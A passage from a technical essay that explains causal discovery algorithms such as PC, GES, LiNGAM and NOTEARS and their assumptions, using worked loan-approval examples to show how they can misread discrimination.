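Substitution gives *X*₂ = *N*₁ + *N*₂ and *X*₃ = *N*₁ − *N*₂ + *N*₃, so *X*₂ and *X*₃ have zero correlation, although *X*₂ directly causes *X*₃. If the noise is not Gaussian, the two are still dependent. A correlation test deletes the link, while a good enough general independence test keeps it. Kugler and colleagues also construct a case in which a link can be detected from the correlations but not from conditional independence. An analyst who uses Fisher's test on such data therefore assumes that zero partial correlations match the graph. This assumption neither implies faithfulness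 nor follows from it.

Decision records usually mix categories such as group and approval with amounts such as income and debt. Tetrad, a package of discovery software from Carnegie Mellon, can search mixed data, but the search assumes that each amount is Gaussian once its categorical causes are known, which is rarely true of incomes. The alternative is to sort the amounts into bins, which according to Glymour and colleagues has "a terrible cost in effective sample size". Binning can also create false links. Suppose the bank requires an income of $50,000 but the analyst's "high income" bin starts at $40,000. If a larger share of group 1's high earners meet the bank's requirement, group still predicts approval within the bin, and PC keeps a link that is not in the bank's rule.

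### Greedy equivalence search

Score-based search replaces the separate tests with one number for each graph. The most common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = log *L* − (*k*/2) · log *n*

Here *L* is the probability of the data under the graph when every conditional probability takes its best-fitting value, *k* is the number of those probabilities that are free to vary, and *n* is the number of records. Adding arrows never reduces the fit, so without the penalty the densest graphs would always score best. (Hasan and colleagues, among others, multiply the score by −2, so that lower is better.) With 1,000 records, each extra parameter lowers the score by ½ log 1,000, or about 3.5 points. A yes-or-no variable has one parameter if it has no causes in the graph, two if it has one yes-or-no cause, and four if it has two.

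Scoring every graph is feasible for four variables, which allow 543 of them, but not for ten, which allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. GES therefore moves from one Markov equivalence class to another by changing one link at a time. It begins with no links. In the *forward phase* it repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most, until no addition helps. In the *backward phase* it removes links in the same way. On the first bank's 1,000 records, the forward phase runs as follows, in rounded points:

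| Step | Addition | Gain in fit | Penalty | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *D* — *A* | 223 | 3 | +220 |
| 2 | *I* → *A*, with *D* → *A* | 277 | 7 | +270 |
| 3 | *G* — *I* | 20 | 3 | +17 |

In step 2, GES could have linked income to approval without a collider. It chooses the collider because income and debt together predict every decision, and this gain in fit outweighs the penalty for the extra parameter. After step 3, adding an arrow from group to approval would not improve the fit and would lower the score by 14 points. Removing any of the three links would also lower the score, so GES stops with the same CPDAG as PC.

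The backward phase had no links to remove here, but in other cases it can. In the empty graph, a link between group and approval would have raised the score by 1.6 points, because the two groups have different approval rates. If GES had added that link first because no better one was available, the link would have become superfluous once income was in the graph, and the backward phase could have removed it.

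The link between group and income remains undirected because both directions get the same score. They fit the data equally well because equivalent graphs can produce the same tables, and they receive the same penalty because both versions have three parameters. *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (Chickering, 2002) notes that many scores have this property, called *score equivalence*. The independencies contain no information about the link's direction, so they would not justify a score that favored one.

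Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved a conjecture of Christopher Meek's and used it to show that this greedy search finds the best graph in the limit of large samples. The result requires independent draws from a single distribution that has a *perfect map*, an acyclic graph over the recorded variables that implies exactly the independencies in the distribution. The score must also be *locally consistent*, meaning that with enough data, adding an arrow raises the score if the arrow captures a dependence that the graph lacks, and lowers it otherwise. BIC meets this requirement for categorical variables modeled with full probability tables and for linear Gaussian models.

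With finite samples, GES can return the wrong class. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, simulated 10,000 records from graphs with 25 or 50 variables and two to four times as many links. GES often returned the wrong class, especially for the denser graphs. The true graph still had a higher BIC score than the one GES returned, so the error came from the search rather than from BIC. GES had added too many links in the forward phase and got stuck at a lower-scoring graph. Nazaret and Blei's version deletes links as soon as doing so improves the score, and it recovered the graphs more accurately and about ten times faster.

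BIC also has a threshold, although the analyst does not see it. With 1,000 records, a link that adds one parameter has to improve the fit by 3.5 points, which is equivalent to testing at about α = 0.009, and the threshold gets stricter with more records. On the 200 records from the second bank, adding an arrow from group to approval, alongside those from income and debt, improves the fit by 8.9 points. The penalty is 10.6 points, because the arrow doubles the number of probabilities needed for approval. GES instead draws an arrow from approval to group, which adds only one parameter. If the analyst rules out that arrow because approval comes after group membership, GES links group to income and shows no direct discrimination. With all 1,000 records, GES finds the discrimination.

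### Why scoring needs the same assumptions

Score-based search also needs faithfulness. Suppose a third bank equalizes approval rates by turning away a third of group 1's qualified applicants, so that it approves 80 people from each group of 500. If the file has only group, income and approval, the true graph links all three, because income and group both affect the decision. But group and approval are independent overall. The graph *G* → *I* ← *A* therefore fits the data exactly as well and has six parameters instead of seven, so BIC prefers it. GES and PC would both report that approval affects income and that group has no effect on approval.

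Time order helps GES more than PC here. If the analyst rules out arrows from approval to income, GES can no longer choose the false graph, and with enough records BIC selects the true one. PC deletes the link between group and approval in its first round, and knowing the time order does not restore it.

Causal sufficiency is just as necessary. Suppose a lender looks only at an applicant's job and debt, and the job also influences income but is missing from the dataset. Income and debt are then independent overall but dependent given approval, so both PC and GES return *I* → *A* ← *D*. That graph is a perfect map of the recorded variables, so Chickering's theorem applies to GES. But the arrow from income to approval is false, because an applicant who got a raise in the same job would be no more likely to be approved.

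Chickering and Meek (2013), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, proved a weaker guarantee for GES that can hold even with hidden variables and selection. In large samples, GES finds a graph that can represent the distribution and that contains no simpler graph that can. Such a graph is useful for prediction, but its arrows need not represent causes. FCI, a relative of PC, allows for hidden common causes but identifies fewer arrows as a result.

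### Direction from the shape of the data

Other methods orient more edges by making assumptions about the equations that relate each variable to its causes. The best known, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise, and that at most one noise term is Gaussian.

Suppose that salary *X* affects the loan amount *Y* that people request, with both measured from their averages in convenient units. Let *Y* = *X* + *E*, where *X* and *E* are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A regression of *Y* on *X* leaves *E* as the residual, which is independent of *X*. The reverse regression predicts *X* as *Y*/2 and leaves the residual (*X* − *E*)/2, which is uncorrelated with *Y* but depends on it. When *Y* has its maximum value of 2, *X* and *E* must both be 1, so the residual is 0. When *Y* is 0, the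 residual can be anything from −1 to 1. Only the regression in the true causal direction leaves a residual that is independent of the predictor. If *X* and *E* were Gaussian, both regressions would do so, and the method could not identify the direction.

Additive noise models apply the same idea to curved relationships, with *Y* = *f*(*X*) + *E*. A more general model also allows the whole sum to be distorted. Glymour and colleagues report that the causal direction can be identified under this model in all but five special cases, including the linear Gaussian one. They also warn that the results can mislead if the assumed form is too narrow for the real process. None of these methods handles hidden common causes straightforwardly.

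They help little with the link between group and income in the loan example, where both columns have only two values. Glymour and colleagues write that the direction between such variables is hard to recover unless the analyst knows precisely what kind of mechanism produced the effect. In decision data, the protected attribute and the decision are usually categorical variables like these.

Even when its assumptions hold, LiNGAM may not be the best choice. Kugler and colleagues simulated linear, non-Gaussian data with 50 variables and 1,000 records. They compared DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM that is insensitive to units of measurement, with FLOP, a search that uses BIC. FLOP cannot distinguish equivalent graphs, so the researchers picked one graph at random from the equivalence class it returned. On ordinary random graphs, FLOP still made fewer errors, because colliders determined most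 of the directions. On long chains without colliders, DirectLiNGAM did better, because FLOP's directions depended entirely on the random pick.

### NOTEARS and the units of measurement

NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, turns the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem. It puts the weight of every possible arrow into a matrix *W* and minimises the squared error of predicting each column from its supposed causes, plus a penalty on the weights. The difficulty is to rule out loops. NOTEARS does this by requiring that

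tr(*e*^(*W*∘*W*)) − *d* = 0

where *d* is the number of variables and *W*∘*W* contains the squared weights. The diagonal of the matrix exponential adds up the weights of all routes from a variable back to itself, on top of a 1 for each variable. The left side is therefore zero exactly when there are no loops. An ordinary gradient-based optimiser can then adjust all the arrows at once, and the output is a fully directed graph.

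NOTEARS did remarkably well on simulated data, even at finding arrow directions that independence relations do not determine. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traces this success to the variables' variances. For two variables with correlation *r*, the total squared error is Var(*X*) + (1 − *r*²)Var(*Y*) for the arrow *X* → *Y*, and Var(*Y*) + (1 − *r*²)Var(*X*) for the reverse arrow. The first error minus the second is *r*²(Var(*X*) − Var(*Y*)), so the better-fitting arrow always runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger.

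In the usual simulations, variance does tend to grow along the arrows, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. Reisach and colleagues found that, on average, more than 94% of the directed paths in their simulated linear graphs led from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions performed as well as NOTEARS. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS no longer recovered the true graph or its equivalence class.

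Decision data have no natural scale. Income may have a larger variance than debt only because the file gives income in dollars and debt in thousands of dollars. An approval column coded 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, while income in dollars has a variance in the millions or more. With only these two columns, least squares would draw an arrow from approval to income.

Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, tested twelve methods while breaking eight assumptions. These are some of their average error counts on linear data with ten variables and 2,000 records, where an error is a missing, extra or reversed link:

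| Method | Original data | Rescaled | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Cancelling effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 26.1 |
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| GES | 13.8 | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 17.8 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 19.6 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 17.6 | 19.7 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that NOTEARS and its relatives are robust to everything except changes of scale. The methods' reliance on scale probably explains much of that robustness. In the other columns, the variables kept their simulated scales, so the helpful pattern in the variances could still guide the search. The original data also had noise of equal variance for every variable, a condition under which least squares provably finds the true graph in large samples. DirectLiNGAM was at a disadvantage because it needs non-Gaussian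 noise, and the noise was Gaussian.

Yi and colleagues evaluated all the methods leniently. They chose the best settings for each dataset using the true graph, which an auditor does not have, and they counted undirected links as correct. Even so, GES made almost as many errors as a random graph when there were hidden common causes.

### Choosing a method

Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers often choose between sets of assumptions by convention, and that the field has no shared standard for comparing them. For decision data, the units and column types rule out some options. All the methods below assume that the graph has no loops, the records are independent draws from one distribution, and there are no hidden common causes.

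| Method | Further assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness; an independence test that suits the data | CPDAG |
| GES with BIC | A perfect map, which includes faithfulness; a suitable model, usually full tables or linear Gaussian equations | CPDAG |
| LiNGAM | Linear equations; at most one Gaussian noise term | Fully directed graph with weights |
| Additive noise models | Noise added to a function of the causes; no exceptional case such as linear Gaussian equations | Fully directed graph with fitted functions |
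| NOTEARS with squared error | Linear equations; noise variances equal, or nearly so, in the units of the file | Fully directed graph with weights |

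## The causal Markov condition and the choice of variables

PC and GES can both get from probabilities to causes only because of the causal Markov condition. Take a causal graph over a set of variables. For any variable *X*, write pa(*X*) for its direct causes in the graph and *N* for all the other variables that *X* does not affect, directly or indirectly. The condition is that

P(*x* | pa(*x*), *n*) = P(*x* | pa(*x*))

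In the loan graph, *G* → *I* → *A* ← *D*, the causal Markov condition implies that approval is independent of group given income and debt. The condition is equivalent to the product formula used earlier.

### The argument from independent noise

For a structural causal model, anyone can prove the condition in four steps:

1. The graph has no loops, so substituting the equations into one another eventually leaves only noise terms. Each variable is then a function of its own noise term and those of its direct and indirect causes.
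2. The noise term of *X* therefore enters only *X* and the variables that *X* affects. In the loan graph, *U*₄ enters only approval.
3. Everything that *X* does not affect, including its direct causes, is a function of the other noise terms. Because the noise terms are jointly independent, the noise term of *X* is independent of all of it.
4. With the direct causes held fixed, only the noise term of *X* can still change *X*. Learning *N* does not change the probabilities for that noise term, so it does not change the probabilities for *X* either.

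The proof assumes an acyclic graph and independent noise terms, and an unrecorded common cause would violate the second assumption. It also assumes that the columns are variables for which such equations exist. Neither *Causation, Prediction, and Search* nor an algorithm can determine whether this is true of a bank's files. A conference abstract on causal search algorithms, *Are algorithms necessarily biased?*, lists rules for choosing variables, which it connects with Woodward's work. They include that researchers can manipulate each variable independently and that each has unambiguous effects on the others, and race and sex may not meet either condition.

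### Whether race and sex can cause their own constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Pearl's graph has arrows from sex to department choice and from both to admission, and Pearl reads the direct arrow from sex to admission as intentional discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the arrow from sex to department choice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

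1. The arrow requires two distinct things, either of which somebody could in principle change while every other mechanism in the graph stayed the same. This requirement is called *modularity*.
2. As a social category, sex consists partly of patterns such as which subjects men and women study.
3. A thing does not cause what it consists of. Causes come before their effects, but a thing and its constituents exist at the same time.
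4. Changing a constituent across society changes what the category is, and so may change how it affects everything else. The other mechanisms therefore need not stay the same.
5. The arrow therefore misdescribes the relation, and the division into direct and indirect effects loses its basis.

The objection is that the intervention would leave us with a different variable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and then asking about the properties of water. Pearl usually answers doubts about modularity by saying that nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, but that does not address whether the variable would still be the same one.

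Most of the dispute is about step 2. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend it by imagining an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the kind of wrong people mean by sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect anyone's social position. If sex were only a bodily trait, they argue, rejecting people for it would be no different. A critic can accept the example but resist the conclusion, because sex discrimination may be especially wrong due to the social consequences of sex, which need not be part of what sex is.

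Step 4 concerns society as a whole. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a single Catholic can stop attending Mass and remain a Catholic. Their argument is therefore more damaging to the claim that the gap would close if both groups had the same incomes than to the claim that this officer would have approved the same form from someone in the other group.

Suppose the group variable in the loan example is race, and race consists partly of economic position, as some philosophers hold. Then *G* → *I* is not a causal arrow. PC would still find a link, because a category is also statistically dependent on its constituents, and the analyst would direct it by time order. The statement "group membership lowered incomes, and this produced the 8-point gap" would be false, even though the gap is real.

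Time order is also less secure for race than it seemed earlier. Adukia, Hornbeck and colleagues (2025) found in *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* that, among people with the same light brown skin tones, the 1870 US census was more likely to classify those who were wealthier or literate as White or Mulatto. In modern data, self-reported race still varies with income and college completion among people with light brown skin. If income influences which group a person reports, the arrow between the two columns runs at least partly from income to group.

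### Perceptions, components and signals

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose treating the decider's perception of race as the cause. Researchers can change this perception by changing the name on a résumé, even though they cannot change the applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

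However, perceived race cannot simply replace race in a graph. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that an employer's perception of an applicant today plays no part in how the applicant got their qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, add that perceiving race is hard to separate from perceiving other things. They cite studies in which black-sounding names triggered beliefs about socioeconomic status and criminal record. A researcher who controls for criminal record must either make the factual assumption, which they find implausible, that perceiving race does not trigger such beliefs, or make the moral judgement that acting on those beliefs is not discrimination.

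Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, split race into elements. Researchers can then study exposure to a racial cue, or compare people within one racial group who differ in an element that can change. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), a later set of slides, calls this a partial solution. The slides also quote a finding that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial category in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

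In *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, Tolbert (2024) compares race to total cholesterol, which is the sum of one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. Raising the total has no definite effect, because the effect depends on which kind rises. Likewise, the category "Black" in American data includes both recent Nigerian immigrants and descendants of enslaved people, whose economic circumstances can differ greatly. Tolbert concludes that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause. So an analyst who replaces the race column with its elements might learn that skin tone affects approval, but could not restate this as an effect of race.

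Weinberger keeps race as the cause, and the experimenter manipulates a *signal* of it by replacing a black applicant's name with one the applicant would plausibly have had if they were white. The name matters only for the information it conveys about race. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but which people in their survey did not perceive that way.

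Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The value of authenticity is a social fact, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The painting is still an original, so authenticity is more than its signals. If race is also more than its signals, names and race can be separate variables even though race is a social construct.

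The same idea can work without an experiment. Grogger and Ridgeway compared racial disparities in traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police cannot identify a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would then be evidence that race influenced the stops.

Weinberger acknowledges that the method needs a limited set of signals. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently in men and women, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Weinberger argues that once any gesture might need adjusting, the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning. A loan form with four fields is an easier case than a job interview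 because it has fewer signals.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think Weinberger's reply gives up too much of the view that race is a social construct. They accept that names and schooling may be part of race, but put race and its constituents in separate causal models. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Both "it pecked because the object was red" and "it pecked because the object was crimson" are true, but a graph with an arrow from red to crimson would be wrong. Race can be a cause in the higher-level model if different ways of changing it have nearly the same effect. Whether they do is largely an empirical question. For example, changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically black university, may affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal".

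This is a good defence of audit studies, but it helps less with causal discovery. An ordinary run of PC takes race, income and education as variables in one table, which Mossé and colleagues avoid if income and education are part of race. To use their solution, the analyst has to decide before the search which columns belong together.

### Noisy and coarse measurements

Suppose the first bank sees each applicant's true income, but the auditor's file has the wrong income category for 20% of applicants. The errors are random and equally common in both groups. The bank still approves exactly those applicants with a high income and low debt.

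| Income in the auditor's file | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 96 of 280 (34%) | 64 of 220 (29%) |
| Low | 24 of 220 (11%) | 16 of 280 (6%) |

At either recorded income, the bank seems to favour group 1 by about 5 points, because holding recorded income fixed does not hold true income fixed. Among applicants whose income is recorded as "high", 240 of 280 (86%) in group 1 really have a high income, compared with 160 of 220 (73%) in group 2.

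With these figures, the formulas for natural effects give a direct effect of −5.2 points and an indirect effect of −2.8. The true values are 0 and −8. An error rate of 20% makes almost two thirds of the gap look like discrimination.

More data would not help. With 1,000 records, a chi-squared test of group and approval given recorded income has *p* = 0.049, so whether PC keeps the link depends on α. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, PC would keep it at any usual threshold. It would be false to conclude from this link that the bank treats applicants with equal incomes differently. The arrow from recorded income to approval is also false, since correcting the auditor's file would not change the bank's decisions.

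The analysis needs the column the decider used, even if another column is more accurate. If the bank had relied on the faulty figures, it would have approved 40% of applicants with a high recorded income in each group, and the false link would have disappeared.

Coarse columns, like the income bins earlier, cause similar trouble. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, but the file has only the number of missed payments over ten years. If group 2's missed payments tend to be more recent, group will predict refusal even among people with the same total. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that averages and other summaries may not preserve the independencies among the original variables.

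A coarse group column can also hide a real disparity. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, point out that people under 30 may fare no worse than people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Data that records only the broader age bands would then show no effect of age on approval, even though age does affect applicants' chances.

### Several deciders in one file

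Now suppose the bank has two branches. North approves everyone with a high income, whatever their debt. South also requires low debt. Neither considers group, but 400 of the 500 applicants in group 1 apply at North, and 400 of the 500 in group 2 apply at South. Within each branch, each group has the same shares of high income and low debt as before.

| High-income applicants | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 |
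|---|---|---|
| North | 240 of 240 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| South | 24 of 60 (40%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| Both branches | 264 of 300 (88%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

Without a column for the branch, group and approval are strongly dependent given income, even with debt also held fixed, so PC would keep a link between them. An analyst who concluded from this link that the loan officers favour group 1 would be wrong about both branches. The bank may still bear some responsibility, because somebody chose to use the stricter rule at the branch where most of group 2 applies. Weinberger mentions redlining, in which lenders treat mostly minority postcodes differently without considering any individual's race.

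The Berkeley figures have the same structure, with departments as the deciders. In Simpson's paradox, an association appears, disappears or reverses when the analyst splits the population. Weinberger, in *Simpson's Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination*, agrees with earlier critics that the paradox undermines uncritical use of benchmark tests for discrimination. Court records that omit the judge's name can mislead in the same way if judges differ in severity and see different mixes of defendants.

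Pooling also makes advice to individuals wrong. Across the two branches, 168 of the 300 applicants with a high income and high debt (56%) got a loan, as did everyone with a high income and low debt. The pooled records therefore suggest that paying off debt raises a high earner's chance of a loan from 56% to 100%. This is wrong at both branches, because the chance was already 100% at North and rises from zero at South.

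### Limited places

The Markov condition relates the columns within one case. The algorithms also assume that the rows are independent, an assumption that fails when applicants compete for a fixed number of loans, jobs or places.

Suppose the first bank can fund only 100 loans and holds a lottery among its 200 qualified applicants, who each have a 50% chance. Another 200 applicants have low debt but a low income. If one of them gets a raise, that person's chance goes from zero to just under 50%. If all 200 get a raise, 400 people enter the lottery and each has a 25% chance, but the bank still makes 100 loans. So a higher income for one of these applicants alone would have given that person about an even chance of a loan, but higher incomes for all of them would not have got more people loans.

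The raises also halve the chances of the 200 people who already qualified, although their own forms have not changed. A correct equation for one applicant's approval would therefore have to include the other applicants' incomes and debts, which are in other rows.

Competition can also produce a false link between group and success. Suppose group 1 mostly applies for jobs with two qualified candidates per vacancy, and group 2 for jobs with four. Equally qualified people would then have a 50% chance of getting the first kind of job and a 25% chance of getting the second. Data that didn't record the vacancy would seem to show employers favouring group 1.

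Adding the vacancy column removes that problem but does not make the rows independent. Suppose 100 vacancies each have one applicant from each group, and group 1 gets 60 of the jobs. A chi-squared test on the 200 rows gives *p* = 0.005, so PC would keep the link between group and hiring at α = 0.01. But when one applicant gets the job, the other doesn't, so there are only 100 independent results. Getting 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a *p*-value of about 0.05, so the conclusion that employers prefer group 1 would be significant at α = 0.01 only because the test counts each vacancy twice.

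## Faithfulness and effects that cancel

Faithfulness is the assumption that no independence in the distribution comes from coincidence or design. It lets causal discovery infer a missing arrow from an independence in the records. The third bank described earlier violated this assumption by equalising its approval rates, so PC and GES both missed the effect of group.

PC does not need all of faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, pick out the two parts it uses:

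- **Adjacency faithfulness**: two variables with a direct link in the true graph are dependent, whichever of the other variables the analyst holds fixed.
- **Orientation faithfulness**: suppose *Y* has a link to *X* and a link to *Z*, but *X* and *Z* have no link to each other. If *Y* is a collider, *X* and *Z* are dependent given any set of variables that includes *Y*. If *Y* is not a collider, they are dependent given any set that leaves *Y* out.

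PC relies on adjacency faithfulness when it deletes links and on orientation faithfulness when it looks for colliders. Some other failures do it no harm. In a chain of four variables, for example, the two ends might happen to be independent, and PC would still return the right links. (Columns computed from other columns break faithfulness too, and the next section deals with them.)

### A lender that equalises its scores

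Suppose a lender gives every applicant an approval score *S*. Group *G* is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and the equations are:

- *I* = −0.5*G* + *U*₁
- *S* = 0.4*I* + 0.2*G* + *U*₂

Lower incomes would reduce group 2's average score by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the lender adds 0.2 to every score in group 2. Substituting the income equation into the score equation gives

*S* = 0.4(−0.5*G* + *U*₁) + 0.2*G* + *U*₂ = 0.4*U*₁ + *U*₂

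Group has dropped out, so the score is independent of group.

PC finds this independence in its first round, so it deletes the link between group and score and keeps the other two. Because group and score are independent without holding income fixed, PC treats income as a collider and returns *G* → *I* ← *S*.

| What PC's graph implies | True of this lender? |
|---|---|
| The two groups have the same average score | Yes |
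| Moving people from one group to the other would not change their average score | Yes |
| The lender does not use group membership | No, it adds 0.2 for group 2 |
| A pay rise would not change an applicant's score | No, each unit of income adds 0.4 |
| The score affects income | No |

Comparing applicants with the same income does not reveal the mistake. Among them, those in group 2 score 0.2 higher on average, but PC's graph also implies a dependence between group and score here, because income is a collider in that graph and holding a collider fixed makes its causes dependent. The false graph implies exactly the independencies found in the records, so more records of the same kind would not show that it is false.

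The usual example of this problem is birth control pills, which affect the risk of thrombosis directly and also lower it by preventing pregnancy (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020, *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*). If the two effects were equal and opposite, the pills and thrombosis would be independent.

### Whether exact cancellation is unlikely

The effect of group on income is *a*, the effect of income on the score is *b*, and the direct effect of group on the score is *c*. The effects cancel only if *c* = −*ab*. The values that satisfy this equation form a surface in a three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. If each effect can take a continuous range of values whatever the others are, exact cancellation has probability zero. This is the standard defence of faithfulness. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*,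 compares exact cancellation to hitting one particular line on a board with an infinitely thin dart.

The weak point is the assumption that the values vary freely. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that rational numbers also take up no space on the number line, yet people meet them all the time because nobody picks numbers from the line at random. Andersen's main example is a sea slug that lives in estuaries, where saltiness varies a lot. Several mechanisms together keep the salt inside the slug's cells constant, so over the usual range it is independent of the salt outside, although the two are causally connected. This balance evolved because slugs with better-balanced mechanisms were more likely to survive and leave offspring. A regulator could have a similar effect on lenders by closing down those with unequal approval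 rates.

Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover object that people can also balance effects on purpose. In an example Weinberger takes from Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, which makes people drive faster and would cause more deaths. The city therefore hires just enough police to keep the number of deaths unchanged. Road improvements and deaths are then independent, although the improvements affect deaths both directly and through speeding.

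Weinberger replies that the city's decision belongs in the graph. The decision depends on the same factors that determine how dangerous the roads are, so it is part of a common cause that the analyst left out. If the city could also have hired nobody, road improvements and deaths are dependent across all the possible decisions, and faithfulness holds in the larger graph. For the lender, the extra variable would record whether the 0.2 adjustment was in force. If half the records were from before the adjustment, group 2's average score would be 0.1 lower overall, and with enough records PC would keep the link.

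This is a good defence of faithfulness as a principle, but it doesn't help an auditor whose records all come from after the adjustment, because the extra column would have the same value in every row.

A lender might also keep adjusting by trial and error, more like a thermostat than a planner. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) argues that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness differently from cancelling paths, that such cases are probably widespread, and that the traditional defences of faithfulness do not cover them.

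### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires decisions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute. To make a linear score *bI* + *cG* satisfy it, a developer has to set *c* = −*ab*, which makes the effects cancel exactly. The criterion therefore requires a cancellation that supposedly has zero probability of happening by coincidence.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes this connection with a model in which a feature *X* equals the protected attribute *A* plus noise. An analyst who wants a linear prediction from *A* and *X* that is independent of *A* can choose *X* − *A*. Silva compares this to creating an unfaithful distribution, because the direct path from *A* to the prediction cancels the path through *X*.

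Parity can also arise when a lender does not use the protected attribute, for example if it awards loans by lottery. Equal approval rates therefore cannot show whether a lender uses group membership, so they are not enough evidence for a discovery algorithm to delete the link.

Parity also does not determine what would have happened to a particular applicant had their group been different. *Counterfactual fairness* requires, roughly, that each person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different. The lender above satisfies it if every applicant would have had the same noise values in the other group, because the score is then 0.4*U*₁ + *U*₂ in both groups.

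Silva shows that parity does not guarantee this in general. For example, suppose every applicant has two potential incomes, one for each group, and the score is the applicant's income measured in standard deviations from their own group's average. With bell-shaped incomes, both groups have the same distribution of scores. An applicant one standard deviation above average would have had an expected score of *ρ* in the other group, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two potential incomes. The applicant's score would be the same in both groups if *ρ* is 1, but would on average fall to 0, the mean score, if *ρ* is 0. No experiment can measure *ρ*, because only one of each applicant's two incomes can be observed.

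Parity can also fail when group has no causal influence on the score. For example, average scores can differ between groups if birthplace influences both group and income, even if group affects neither income nor the score.

### Factors that matter only jointly

Faithfulness can also fail without two paths that cancel. Suppose a bank offers a standard loan and a business loan, and prefers to give standard loans to salaried applicants and business loans to the self-employed. Half the applicants are salaried, and half of each kind ask for each loan. The approval rates are:

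| Applicant | Standard loan | Business loan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This is a noisy version of an exclusive-or rule (XOR), in which the result depends on whether two yes-or-no values differ. Employment and loan type are independent of each other, and neither is associated with approval on its own. PC deletes all three links in its first round, and GES stops at once because no single link improves the fit. An analyst would conclude that neither column affects the decision, even though a self-employed applicant could raise the chance of approval from 20% to 80% by asking for the other type of loan.

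The rule stays completely hidden only because employment and loan type both split evenly. If 60% of each kind of applicant asked for a standard loan, the bank would approve 56% of salaried applicants and 44% of the self-employed, and PC would find a link between employment and approval. It would still miss the link between loan type and approval, because the bank would approve half the applications for each type of loan. Even splits can also result from the sampling, as when an analyst draws equal numbers of records from every category.

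This failure is easier to detect than the lender's. Every pair of variables is independent, but becomes dependent once the analyst holds the remaining variable fixed. No acyclic graph implies that pattern, so an analyst who finds it knows that faithfulness has failed. Marx and colleagues note that the pattern is symmetrical, so it does not show which variable is the common effect. The analyst can identify the common effect from time order, since the bank decides last.

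### Effects that nearly cancel

A real lender would not get the adjustment exactly right. Suppose it adds 0.16 instead of 0.2, which leaves group 2's average score 0.04 below the other group's. If the groups are the same size and the score has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between group and score has a magnitude of 0.02.

In Fisher's *z*-test, a sample correlation *r* from *n* cases is significant at the 5% level when its size times √*n* exceeds about 1.96. If the true correlation is 0.02, the test therefore detects it half the time when 0.02√*n* = 1.96:

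*n* = (1.96 / 0.02)² = 9,604

With 1,000 records, PC would delete the link about nine times in ten.

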